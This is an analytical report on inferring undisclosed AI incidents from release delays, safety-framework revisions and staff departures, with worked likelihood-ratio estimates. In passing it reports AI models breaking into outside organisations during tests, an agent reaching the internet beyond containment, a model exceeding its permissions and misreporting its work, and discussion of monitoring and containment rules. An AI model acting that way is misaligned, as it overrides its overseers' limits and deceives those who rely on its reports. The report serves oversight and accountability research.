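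When Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 in June, its models had already broken into at least one outside organisation, during testing in April. Anthropic found the break-ins in its July review, so as far as anyone knows it was not hiding them when it withdrew the model. An observer who had taken the withdrawal as a sign of an incident would have seemed right when the company disclosed the break-ins a few weeks later, even though the break-ins were unrelated to the withdrawal.

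### Anthropic's pretraining delay and its denial

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining, the initial stage of training, for its next model from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report, states that the delay will last six weeks or more, and longer if the company is not satisfied with its safety progress by January. Outsiders could not have noticed a missed start date, because pretraining happens entirely in-house. Anthropic had already confirmed the delay to Axios, for a report on unreleased models, by 24 November.

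Amodei said the decision to delay was not due to a specific security incident or concern. In a slightly fuller account in HuffPost Greece (2026), he ruled out any safety or security incident and any well-founded concern. He called the delay a precaution.

The denial concerns what caused the delay. It would be true even if Anthropic had undisclosed incidents, as long as none of them prompted the decision. It could also be true if the incidents already public had persuaded the company over several months that its standards were too low. "Well-founded" is also open to interpretation, since someone at Anthropic must judge which concerns qualify.

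Scripps News reports that Anthropic used the time to move technical staff to safety and security work and to set up computing systems that would better protect model weights from theft. These steps do not show whether there was an undisclosed incident, because a company would do much the same after discovering an intruder or when preparing for a more capable model.

Few outsiders could check the denial directly. METR had recently reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff, but its published findings concerned how fast the company was improving its models. California's Office of Emergency Services might hold a relevant incident report but would keep it confidential. Employees are better placed to check the denial, because many would have to know why the company had moved colleagues to new work, and any of them could contradict Amodei.

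A false denial would also be risky for Anthropic, which had listed on the stock market on 19 November. A listed company that knowingly misleads investors about something important risks lawsuits and action by the markets regulator. The denial is therefore some evidence that there was no incident, but not strong evidence. Suppose, with invented figures, that 90 per cent of developers with nothing to hide would issue such a denial when announcing a delay, and that 60 per cent of those hiding an incident would too. The denial's likelihood ratio is then about 0.67, which lowers an estimated 10 per cent chance of an incident to about 7 per cent.

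The delay also has a plausible explanation that involves no hidden event. Amodei had been calling for slower development since September, and on the day of his announcement OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed shared safety standards. Postponing a model made his argument more credible. On balance the denial is believable, but it rests mainly on Anthropic's word and on the fact that no one has contradicted it so far.

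### Delays with technical and commercial causes

Developers missed release dates long before anyone worried about agents escaping from tests. In November 2024, Amodei said only that Claude Opus 3.5, which Anthropic had planned for that year, would arrive "at some point". The Decoder's *Anthropic delays next-gen AI model Opus 3.5 with no new timeline* links this to delays across the industry and to reports of disappointing new models at OpenAI and Google. Amodei said that pretraining alone can take months on tens of thousands of chips, that the hardest problems are often in ordinary software, and that a model's behaviour can change unpredictably between versions. With so many steps, delays are common even when nothing has gone wrong.

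Meta delayed Llama 4 Behemoth for clearly technical reasons. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2025 that the company had moved the release from April to June and then to the autumn or later. Engineers were struggling to improve the model, and staff doubted it was enough of an advance to justify a release.

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI twice postponed the release of an open-weight model, one that anyone can download and run. In June, chief executive Sam Altman attributed the first delay to an unexpected and impressive research result, but gave no details. In July he postponed the release indefinitely for more safety tests, according to Liberal.gr's *Techcrunch*. He pointed out that a company cannot recall weights once it has released them, which is a good reason for extra caution with this kind of model, whatever the tests had found so far.

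Developers sometimes restrict access because they are short of computing power. Siddiqui (2026) writes in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI stopped accepting new subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, its $200 plan, in September 2026 because demand for Astra was straining its capacity. The same article covers Altman's talk of a voluntary safety pause, so a hurried reader could easily have connected the subscription halt to safety concerns.

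Two other cases from 2026 are harder to classify. Mark Zuckerberg said in September that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to the Indian outlet ETV Bharat. Meta had disclosed a breakout of its own that summer, but his description is too general to tell whether the breakout was among those concerns. Google shelved Gemini 3.5 Pro, according to Taiwan's United Daily News, while its lighter Flash models went on to version 3.8. Google may have shelved the model because it did worse than expected in tests, because newer work had made it redundant, or because it had misbehaved.

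### Counting the causes

| Case | Reason given | Who supports it | Type of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3.5, 2024 | Nothing specific | – | Unclear |
| Llama 4 Behemoth, 2025 | Too little improvement | Press report from inside Meta | Technical |
| OpenAI's open-weight model, 2025 | A research result, then more safety tests | OpenAI | Safety testing |
| Claude Fable 5, June 2026 | Export-control order | Anthropic and the US government | Government order |
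| OpenAI's training pause, summer 2026 | Hugging Face attack and Astra's hacking ability | OpenAI; Hugging Face's logs confirm the attack | Incident |
| Anthropic's training pause, summer 2026 | Unauthorised actions in cybersecurity tests | Anthropic | Incident |
| ChatGPT Pro sign-ups, September 2026 | Shortage of computing power | OpenAI | Commercial |
| OpenAI's pause, 20 September to 1 October 2026 | An agent reached the internet | OpenAI | Incident |
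| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Failed internal alignment tests | OpenAI | Safety testing |
| Meta's Muse, 2026 | Safety and security concerns | Meta | Safety precaution |
| Gemini 3.5 Pro, 2026 | Unclear | – | Unclear |
| Anthropic's pretraining, November 2026 | A higher safety standard | Anthropic | Safety precaution |

Incidents caused three of the twelve cases, safety testing or precaution four, technical or commercial trouble two, and a government order one. The causes of the other two remain unclear. None of the twelve was the public's first sign of an incident that the developer was hiding.

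Even if an incident were behind one in four delays, that figure would not be a likelihood ratio, because the table contains only delays. It omits every quarter in which a model came out on time, including quarters in which the developer was concealing something.

The sample is also badly skewed. Nine of the twelve cases come from OpenAI and Anthropic. The three incident-related pauses are on the list only because they were announced by the companies, which had reason to show that they were acting after the Hugging Face attack. A company that paused training because of a software fault would have no similar reason to publicise it. A delay caused by a still-secret incident could also be in the table, listed as precaution or research.

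Press reports can add further errors, and a dataset built from headlines would be wrong about all three of the following cases. Scripps News states that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models, but the Associated Press account mentions only the postponed pretraining. Liberal.gr's headline names GPT-5 as the delayed model, although the article is about an open-weight model. The headline of NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) suggests a security problem at OpenAI, but Jain described a model that exceeded its permissions and misreported its work.

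Even if these twelve delays had been chosen at random, their causes were fully known and none involved a hidden incident, the true share of delays that do could still be as high as 22 per cent at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. The list is useful mainly as evidence that delays have many causes. It gives no reason to treat a delay on its own as strong evidence of a hidden incident, and the invented ratio of 2 used earlier could be too high or too low.

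### Which delays are more telling

A late reversal deserves more attention than a gradual delay. Slow progress usually becomes apparent over months, so a company that cancels a launch weeks beforehand has probably learned something recently. That may not be an incident, though. Safety tests of a finished model necessarily come near the end, which is how GPT-6.1 Astra could fail shortly before its planned launch. The reversal on Fable 5 was even more abrupt, and its cause was outside the company.

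Not explaining a delay is weaker evidence of an incident than it seems, because companies often leave ordinary delays unexplained too. Silence is more informative when a developer that normally explains its changes of plan withdraws an announced date without comment. A specific explanation that other people could contradict, such as a government order, should lower suspicion more than a general reference to safety.

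A pause across several products is probably the most useful of these features, because a flaw in shared research systems can stop work on many models at once, while a weak model delays only its own release. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said the company had paused 25 per cent of its production engineering projects during a security sprint, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. Government orders and computing shortages can also affect several products, but outsiders can often identify an order, and a shortage tends to restrict whatever uses the most computing power.

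The kind of work a developer stops is therefore as important as the amount. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI shut down work in which models could run code or reach the internet, however much computing power that work used. If a developer suddenly disabled web access and code execution in several products while ordinary chat continued, a containment failure would be a better explanation than a chip shortage. An observer would still need to rule out the possibility that the developer was fixing a flaw an outside researcher had reported.

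## Changes to published safety frameworks

Outsiders can compare successive versions of a developer's published safety framework. An incident may lead the developer to tighten a rule that failed, or to loosen or redefine one that it has broken or is about to break.

OpenAI tightened its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack. Until then, it had mainly monitored internal deployments and the training runs it thought riskiest. In August 2026, it admitted that this left out some runs in which models used tools. Nobody was monitoring the model that escaped, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

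In October 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and found that it had finished a round of evaluations three days late. It then loosened the policy by extending the interval between evaluations from three months to six. Anthropic (2026) admits the lapse on the web page that lists the policy's versions, and explains that the extra days allowed better tests. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* gives only a general reason, that the three-month cycle made teams favour frequent tests over thorough ones. Both accounts may be true, but someone who read only the changelog would not learn that Anthropic had missed a deadline. This lapse was trivial, but a company could present a more serious one in the same way.

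Most revisions probably have other causes, such as a new legal requirement, new model abilities or wording that readers found unclear. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve companies with published frameworks, some already updated. Anthropic alone issued seven new versions between March 2025 and July 2026, and five of the seven quarters from January 2025 to September 2026 had at least one.

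If Anthropic revises its policy in five of every seven quarters without an incident, the fact of a revision is very weak evidence of an incident, and an observer has to look at what changed. Even if every incident led to a revision, the likelihood ratio could not exceed 7/5, or 1.4, which would raise an estimated probability of an incident from 10 per cent to about 13 per cent.

A safety framework change made shortly before a developer discloses an incident may be unrelated to that incident. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on 8 July 2026, about three weeks before the company disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations. One of the five changes in that version reduced the number of staff entitled to see unredacted risk reports, from everyone with regular clearance to at least 200 people. But none of the changes concerned how Anthropic contains models during tests,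 so the timing was probably a coincidence.

### Archives and trackers

The simplest way to find changes to a policy is to save copies of it and compare them with software. Anthropic posts marked-up comparisons for most recent versions of its policy, though not for the complete rewrite of February 2026. Other companies' pages may change without notice, so outsiders rely on archives and automated trackers.

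The tracker ConductAtlas (2026) holds copies of OpenAI's safety page from 2 June and 19 August 2026. It stores each copy with a hash, a string of characters computed from the text. Any edit changes the hash, so software can detect it without anyone reading the page.

Detecting an edit is much easier than judging its importance. In August OpenAI replaced a web page's featured link to its safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, with a link to its post about slowing development. ConductAtlas' *OpenAI Safety Standards* (2026) rated the change low in severity and neutral for users. That rating may be fair for the page, but OpenAI had just announced that it was rewriting the framework itself.

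The Midas Project, an AI watchdog group, runs a tracker called Watchtower that covers changes to safety policies and apparent violations of them. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher sorts the group's findings into companies evading their rules, ignoring them and changing them. Comparing archived copies of a policy would reveal only the changes, since evading or ignoring a rule leaves the text as it was. Finding those cases takes someone who knows the policy and reads what the company publishes about each new model. The Midas Project campaigns for stricter oversight, so its conclusions need checking against the documents, which are usually public.

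### Inferring rules from refusals

A company can also change its rules without publishing anything, in which case its models' behaviour may be the only evidence. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Watchman, a system that looks for such changes by tracking when models refuse user requests. The study covered rules on social and political content rather than safety frameworks, but the method could be useful for both.

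The researchers compiled 421 topics, 401 from the Pew Research Center's list of public issues and 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They matched the topics to 3,121 Wikipedia articles, and about every two weeks they asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 and the Chinese model DeepSeek to repeat each article. Software counted a reply as a refusal if it contained a phrase such as "I can't repeat". The researchers used the same version of each article every time, so any change in the refusal rate had to come from the model or from chance.

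GPT-4.1 refused 3.9 per cent of the articles and GPT-5 refused 1.2 per cent. OpenAI had announced that GPT-5 would refuse less often, so AI Watchman correctly detected a known change. It also detected changes that OpenAI had not announced. Between 18 August and 1 September 2025, GPT-4.1's refusal rate for articles on Israel's global image rose from 20 to 60 per cent, while GPT-5 showed no such increase. In early September, GPT-5's refusal rate on abortion rose from zero to 20 per cent, and GPT-4.1's reached 30 per cent about a week later.

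These percentages are based on very few articles, about ten per topic, and GPT-5's rise on abortion came from just two. Because a model can answer the same request differently each time, the researchers sent some requests to GPT-4.1 another 100 times. It refused "History of abortion" every time and never refused "Skilled worker", an unrelated control. It refused "Anti-abortion movements" 75 times, although it had repeated that article in the regular runs. At that rate, a single run would show no refusal one time in four, so single runs can easily mislead.

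Dai and colleagues concluded that refusals on abortion probably increased. They could not establish that OpenAI had changed a policy, since an unrelated system update or chance might explain the pattern. More repetition would help rule out chance, but they estimated that running the system weekly for a year would already cost between $11,180 and $14,300 in fees. Enough repetition to give margins of error could multiply that by a hundred, to more than $1 million.

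An outsider could look for incidents by sending public models a fixed set of hacking and web-browsing requests and watching for a sudden rise in refusals. Such a rise might follow a containment failure, but it could just as easily follow a new filter like the one Anthropic added to Fable 5. Outsiders also cannot use this method to test unreleased models, such as the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack.

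### Anthropic's security standard, May 2025

Anthropic's policy groups safeguards into AI Safety Levels. The third, ASL-3, includes a security standard meant to prevent theft of a model's weights. On 14 May 2025 Anthropic narrowed the range of attackers the standard must stop. The standard had previously excluded only highly sophisticated insiders compromised by a state. The new version excluded all state-compromised insiders and all "sophisticated insiders". Eight days later the company launched Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

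Anthropic argued that the dangers ASL-3 addresses do not depend much on insiders. It thought people seeking help with chemical or biological weapons were more likely to use a universal jailbreak, a technique that lets many users get past a model's safeguards, than to steal the weights, and that few employees could steal them. For models that automate AI research, the company worried mainly about sabotage by the model from inside, which requires no theft.

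Critics replied that a stolen model could spread widely whatever the thief's motive. They also pointed out that criminals often break in through an employee's account, so a company that is vulnerable to insiders may also be vulnerable to outsiders. Some suspected that Anthropic's security met the new standard but not the old one. If so, the company might have been in breach of its own framework until it changed the text.

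The timing fits that suspicion, but it could also have an innocent explanation, since companies tend to examine a standard most closely when it is about to apply for the first time. Anthropic had anticipated needing the standard since its previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and described launching Opus 4 under ASL-3 as a precaution taken before it was sure the model needed it. No undisclosed incident is known to have prompted the change. Even if the critics were right about a gap in the company's defences, that would not be evidence that anyone had exploited it.

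The launch also drew attention to Anthropic's 2023 commitment to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found no definition in the May 2025 policy. A spokesperson called the 2023 policy "outdated" and pointed to the October 2024 revision. The changelog's March 2025 entry shows that Anthropic also dropped a related commitment to define the next level's evaluations in advance. A reader who compared only the two most recent versions in May would have missed both changes.

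### Anthropic's rewrite, February 2026

Version 3.0 of the policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, changed much more. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic had originally committed to pausing development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. The new version replaced that commitment with a promise to delay in narrower circumstances, such as when Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors. Anthropic also began publishing nonbinding safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

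Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for changing its safety framework: tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, governments had moved slowly on AI safety, and the company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. On the last point, it cited a RAND report that describes the highest level of security for model weights as "currently not possible".

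Anthropic appears to have loosened a rule before it had to obey it, and it largely acknowledged this when it wrote that it was restructuring the policy "before we reach these higher levels". Two weeks earlier, it had determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that this was becoming harder to rule out. Gallagher reports that Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, described "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable decisions under that pressure.

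No undisclosed incident is known to have prompted this rewrite either. The earliest break-in that Anthropic has disclosed happened in April 2026, so it cannot have caused the February change. The commercial and political reasons are enough to explain the rewrite.

### OpenAI's rewrite, August 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In its blog post, OpenAI attributed the rewrite to the Hugging Face attack and the early evidence about Astra's hacking ability. But in a briefing the same day, the company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune.

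Wider monitoring and stricter isolation of research systems look like a direct reaction to a break-in by an unmonitored model. The broader rewrite may well have had other causes, because a framework written mostly in 2023 would have needed updating for Astra anyway.

One of the new rules covers likely breaches of a critical security boundary. When monitoring finds one, it alerts the safety, security and research teams, and staff must pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule would have applied to the alert of 27 June, when on-call staff advised that the run could continue. A careful reader in August might have guessed from the rule that staff had let an activity continue after a similar alert. But a prudent company could adopt the same rule without ever having ignored an alert, so the reader would have needed other evidence to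 support the guess.

When OpenAI announced the rewrite, it still had not disclosed the early-July takeover of its internal system. The takeover may have influenced the new rules, so someone who inferred from the rewrite that there was a further hidden incident would have been right, but would have had little basis for confidence.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Sometimes a company departs from its safety framework without changing the text. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that was the first it rated "High" for cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project claimed that this rating should have triggered safeguards against misalignment, which are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities, and that OpenAI released the model without them. California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own frameworks,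 so a breach could also be illegal (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

OpenAI replied that it was "confident in our compliance". It called the framework's wording ambiguous and argued that the extra safeguards were necessary only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. OpenAI said its tests and internal experts had found no such ability in GPT-5.3-Codex, but acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests.

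The Midas Project noted that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led public benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI safety advocacy group, wrote that he did not find the framework ambiguous. California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

Whoever was right about the wording, the dispute gave outsiders more information than most revisions do. It identified a specific model, rule and set of missing safeguards, and anyone could compare the framework with OpenAI's safety report. OpenAI had to answer in public, and its answer exposed a weakness in its tests. Comparing versions of the framework would have revealed nothing, because OpenAI had explained its reading of the rule in the safety report and had not changed the framework.

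A mismatch of this kind means that a company may be working without a safeguard it once thought necessary, which makes future incidents more likely. It is not evidence that an incident has already happened, so it is mainly a reason to start from a higher base rate. OpenAI's containment failures came to light within months, but they involved different models, and no public evidence shows that the disputed safeguards would have prevented them.

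Watchtower lists similar mismatches at other companies. In August 2025 xAI published a rule against deploying any model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9 per cent of the time on the test, and argued that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Google promised in its framework to run new evaluations when an update materially improved performance. In February 2026 it released a version of its Deep Think mode that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning benchmark, compared with 31.1 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro. When asked about new risk evaluations, Google first pointed to those of the older model and later said it had carried out more.

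A mismatch can also emerge after an incident. Four days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) reported that Encode and the Midas Project thought the models involved had met the framework's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability. If so, OpenAI should have applied stricter safeguards before the attack. The company did not answer Fortune's specific questions about this.

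### California's duty to justify changes

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) also requires a large frontier developer that makes a "material modification" to its framework to publish the new text "and a justification for that modification within 30 days". Large frontier developers are those with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law's definitions do not cover what makes a modification material, so the developer makes the first judgment.

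The duty weakens the signal in one respect, because the law also requires these companies to review their frameworks at least once a year and update them as appropriate. Routine updates will therefore become more common, and each will come with an explanation whether or not anything went wrong.

The duty may also apply to a different document from the one outsiders watch. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it, which Gallagher describes as much thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices align with the new legal requirements, while keeping the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach. If the law covers only the compliance documents, a company has no legal duty to explain changes to its better-known framework.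 Anthropic explained its February rewrite at length, though the law may not have required it to.

Where the duty applies, the law requires a company to justify the change but not to disclose the events that led to it. A company that had just broken a containment rule could truthfully write that the old rule was too rigid. Anthropic's two accounts of its missed deadline show how easily a general reason can leave out the event behind it. A company may also redact parts of the document to protect trade secrets or cybersecurity, though it must describe the redactions as far as it safely can and keep the unredacted information for five years.

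Companies will therefore probably use standard phrases in most cases, and an outsider learns nothing from them because they fit every revision. A specific justification is more useful because people can dispute it, as critics did when Anthropic narrowed its security standard in 2025. But it can also expose the company to liability. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with a framework, except those made reasonably and in good faith. If a company knowingly broke a rule, then loosened it and gave a justification implying that it had complied, it could be liable once the facts came out. Its lawyers might respond by making the justification vaguer. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which Gallagher thinks does little to deter companies worth hundreds of billions.

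## Staff departures

Companies write their own safety frameworks and choose how to explain changes to them, but they have less control over people who leave. A former employee may know about an undisclosed incident and feel freer to talk about it. But people often change jobs, and AI researchers get unusually good offers, so a departure may have nothing to do with an incident.

### Why an incident makes some people leave and others stay

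After an incident, some staff may resign in protest at how managers handled it or at a decision to keep it secret. Managers may dismiss someone they blame. Others may leave because they lose confidence that the company can control its models, even if they think it handled this failure well. Some may also leave before the news comes out to protect their reputations.

An incident also gives people reasons to stay. The engineers who know the affected systems have to investigate and repair them. Company lawyers may tell staff to keep records and not discuss the matter, and someone who resigns during an inquiry may worry about looking guilty. The researcher Jacob Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that Anthropic's employees must stay six months before their shares vest, or become theirs to keep, so someone who learns of an incident in the fifth month has a financial reason to wait. Departures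 may therefore come long after an incident or not at all, and a stable workforce is weak evidence that nothing happened.

Most departures have causes other than an incident. Researchers leave to found companies or because a reorganisation abolished their team. A share sale can make staff rich enough to stop working. Anthropic listed on the stock market in November 2026, and newly listed companies commonly bar staff from selling shares for up to six months. If Anthropic has such a rule, the end of the ban would be enough to explain a rise in departures in the spring of 2027.

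Competitors' offers can draw away several researchers in quick succession. Within about a week in late June 2025, news outlets reported that Meta had hired eight researchers from OpenAI for its new superintelligence group, including the three who had set up OpenAI's Zurich office. Altman said Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though one of the Zurich researchers denied receiving one. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told colleagues it felt as if someone had "broken into our home and stolen something". No incident is known to have prompted the departures. Outsiders could recognise the commercial cause because all eight had gone to the same employer, which was openly recruiting.

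### Telling a cluster from ordinary turnover

Before treating several departures as a signal, an observer should work out how many to expect. For a team of *N* people with a yearly attrition rate *a* (the fraction who leave in a year), the expected number of departures over a period of *t* years is

λ = *N* × *a* × *t*

If people leave independently and at a steady rate, the number of departures approximately follows a Poisson distribution, the standard description of how often unconnected events occur. The probability of *k* or more departures is

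P(*k* or more) = 1 − e^−λ × (1 + λ + λ²/2! + … + λ^(*k*−1)/(*k*−1)!)

Suppose a safety team of 40 people loses 15 per cent of its members a year. The expected number of departures in a quarter is 40 × 0.15 × 0.25, or 1.5. Under a Poisson distribution with that mean, the probability of five or more departures in a quarter is 1.9 per cent.

The 1.9 per cent figure is the chance of such a cluster in an ordinary quarter, so it does not imply a 98 per cent chance that something is wrong. The likelihood ratios in the table below are based on the assumption that a serious incident doubles the expected number of departures to three. The last column adds the assumption that something else, such as a rival's recruiting drive or a share sale, also doubles the expected number in one in five of the quarters without an incident.

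| Departures in the quarter | Chance in an ordinary quarter | Chance after an incident | Likelihood ratio | Likelihood ratio allowing for other causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 or more | 19% | 58% | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 4 or more | 6.6% | 35% | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| 5 or more | 1.9% | 18% | 9.9 | 3.6 |
| 6 or more | 0.4% | 8% | 19 | 4.1 |

If the initial estimate of the probability of an incident is 10 per cent, five or more departures raise it to 52 per cent if nothing else can cause a cluster of departures, but only to 28 per cent if other things can. On these assumptions, the ratio in the last column stays below 5 however many people leave, because a recruiting drive can cause as many departures as an incident, and as quickly. The observer would learn more by finding out where people went than by counting the departures more carefully.

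The answer also depends heavily on the attrition rate, which outsiders rarely know. If the team normally lost 30 per cent of its members a year, the chance of five or more departures in an ordinary quarter would be 18 per cent. Published rates can also mislead. Anthropic's stock-market filing gave its "regrettable attrition" as 1 per cent for the 12 months to September 2026, according to Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026). The term usually covers only people the company wanted to keep. At 1 per cent, a team of 40 would lose one person every two and a half years. Comparing that rate with a list of everyone who had left would make ordinary turnover look like a cluster.

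People do not leave independently either. Friends follow one another to new jobs, and colleagues hired together have shares that vest at the same time. The Poisson formula therefore underestimates the probability of large clusters of ordinary departures.

Choosing the period after noticing the departures makes a cluster seem more unusual than it is. The 1.9 per cent figure applies to a quarter that the observer picked in advance. In the invented team, the chance of at least five departures in any three-month period during a year, starting on any day, is about 17 per cent, by a standard approximation for moving windows. An observer who watched five such teams for a year would have about a 60 per cent chance of seeing a cluster of that size in at least one. Deciding afterwards who counts as a member of the safety team causes the same problem. An observer can avoid it by fixing the team and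 the period beforehand, or by using the higher probability for the moving window.

### Evidence from boards and auditors

Nobody has tested whether departures from AI developers predict incidents. *Do independent director departures predict future bad events?* (Fahlenbrach, Low and Stulz, 2015) examined a similar question at other companies, looking at board members who are not employees. The sample covered 2,282 American companies from 1999 to 2010 and included 7,154 departures.

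Most directors leave for predictable reasons, above all age. The researchers therefore used a statistical model to estimate each director's chance of staying another year, based on facts such as age, attendance and other jobs. One version also included the company's performance. They called a departure a surprise if the director's estimated chance of staying was above 75 per cent. About 30 per cent of departures were surprises.

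Surprise departures predicted trouble over the following 12 months, although departures as a whole did not. The probability that a company would restate its accounts because of irregularities averaged 1.57 per cent, and it was 0.4 percentage points higher after a surprise departure. The probability of a shareholder lawsuit alleging fraud averaged 3.78 per cent and was 0.9 points higher. The probability of at least one restatement, lawsuit, extreme share-price fall or bad acquisition averaged 18.8 per cent, and it was 3.1 to 3.3 points higher after a surprise departure.

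These effects are real but small. They correspond to a likelihood ratio of about 1.2, which would raise a 10 per cent estimate to about 12 per cent. Some AI departures may be more informative, because an engineer who works on a failing system every day should know more than a director who attends occasional meetings. But outsiders have no comparable model for deciding which AI departures are surprising.

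Fahlenbrach and colleagues also tested whether losing a director caused the trouble or whether directors left because they saw it coming. They looked at 124 directors' deaths, because a death, unlike a resignation, can't be a response to an expected restatement. Bad events overall did not rise significantly after these deaths, which suggests that the other directors had left because they expected trouble. However, the small number of deaths limits the test's statistical power, and extreme share-price falls did become more likely after a death, so for that outcome the departure itself may be a cause.

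Executives also often leave because they get the blame. *A changing of the guard* (Arthaud-Day, Certo and colleagues, 2006) found that chief executives and finance chiefs of companies that had filed a material restatement were more than twice as likely to leave as those in a matched sample. But a departure after the announcement gives no early warning. Audit Analytics' *CFO and Auditor Departures Near Restatements* has the same limitation. About 37 per cent of companies that restated their accounts lost a finance chief or auditor around that time, compared with about 24 per cent of all companies in a given year. The first figure includes finance chiefs who left between three months before the restatement and nine months after it, so many of these departures probably came too late to warn anyone.

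Auditor dismissals are a better test of whether official explanations are useful. American companies must disclose disagreements with an auditor they dismiss. Jeffrey Burks and Jennifer Stevens studied about 1,400 dismissals and found that these disclosures did not predict restatements, but the date of the dismissal did (Roddel 2021, *Disclosures on auditor firings are useless in forecasting restatement trouble, study shows*). Companies usually appoint auditors early in the financial year, so a dismissal in the second half means that the company has changed its mind within months. Restatements were roughly 40 per cent more likely after these late dismissals.

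An auditor's resignation may be more informative than a dismissal, because the auditor makes the decision. *Do auditor resignations reduce uncertainty about the quality of firms' financial reporting?* examined 109 resignations from 1994 to 1998, about a quarter of which came with a disclosed disagreement over accounting or internal controls. The former client's share price fell in those cases and did not react in the rest. Share price reactions reflect what investors believed, and they may have been wrong to ignore the unexplained resignations.

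### OpenAI in 2024

Several people who worked on safety left OpenAI in the spring of 2024. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike resigned within hours of each other in May, and the company dissolved the superalignment team they had jointly led, which worked on controlling AI systems more capable than people. Sutskever wrote that he was confident OpenAI would build safe AI, and soon founded his own company. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power, and he joined Anthropic.

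Outsiders could infer little from the silence of others who left. Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that month that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign lifelong non-disparagement terms, which forbade them to criticise the company or reveal that the terms existed. People who refused could lose their vested shares. Someone who knew of an incident would therefore have been as silent as someone who had found a better job. Altman apologised and said that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested shares, and the company released most former employees from the terms.

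Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had left in April, refused to sign OpenAI's non-disparagement agreement, risking shares that he said made up about 85 per cent of his family's net worth. He explained that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders to handle very advanced AI responsibly. In June he told the New York Times that Microsoft had tested an early version of GPT-4 in India in 2022 without the approval of the two companies' joint safety board. Microsoft denied this, then confirmed it. The episode was a breach of procedure, not a hack or an escaped model, but outsiders learned of it because a former employee had described a specific event that Microsoft could check.

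In July 2024 the New York Times reported that a hacker had got into OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from staff discussions. Executives had told employees and the board in April 2023 but had not told the public or the FBI, so the public learned of the breach at least 15 months after it happened.

OpenAI was hiding a break-in when Sutskever and Leike left in the spring, but their departures were weak evidence of it. They left about a year after it happened, and Leike mentioned security only in a list of subjects that he thought deserved more attention. The useful clue came from Leopold Aschenbrenner, another member of the superalignment team, whom OpenAI had dismissed that April over an alleged leak. He disclosed on a podcast in June that he had written to the board about the company's weak defences after a major security incident. He believed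 that his warnings had contributed to his dismissal, which OpenAI denied.

### Anthropic in 2026

*AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported in February that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly quit within the same week. Mrinank Sharma, who had led Anthropic's safeguards research team, wrote that the world was in peril from AI, biological weapons and a series of connected crises. He also wrote that he had seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he described no incident. Anthropic's earliest disclosed break-in happened two months after he left. Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over its decision to test advertising in ChatGPT. The stated reasons for the two resignations had little in common, although headlines made them look like a cluster.

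Jacob Coxon, who had worked on pretraining, announced his resignation from Anthropic on 8 September. His post received more than 100 million views. He accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives" in a race to build AI that can improve itself, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left two months before any of his shares would have vested.

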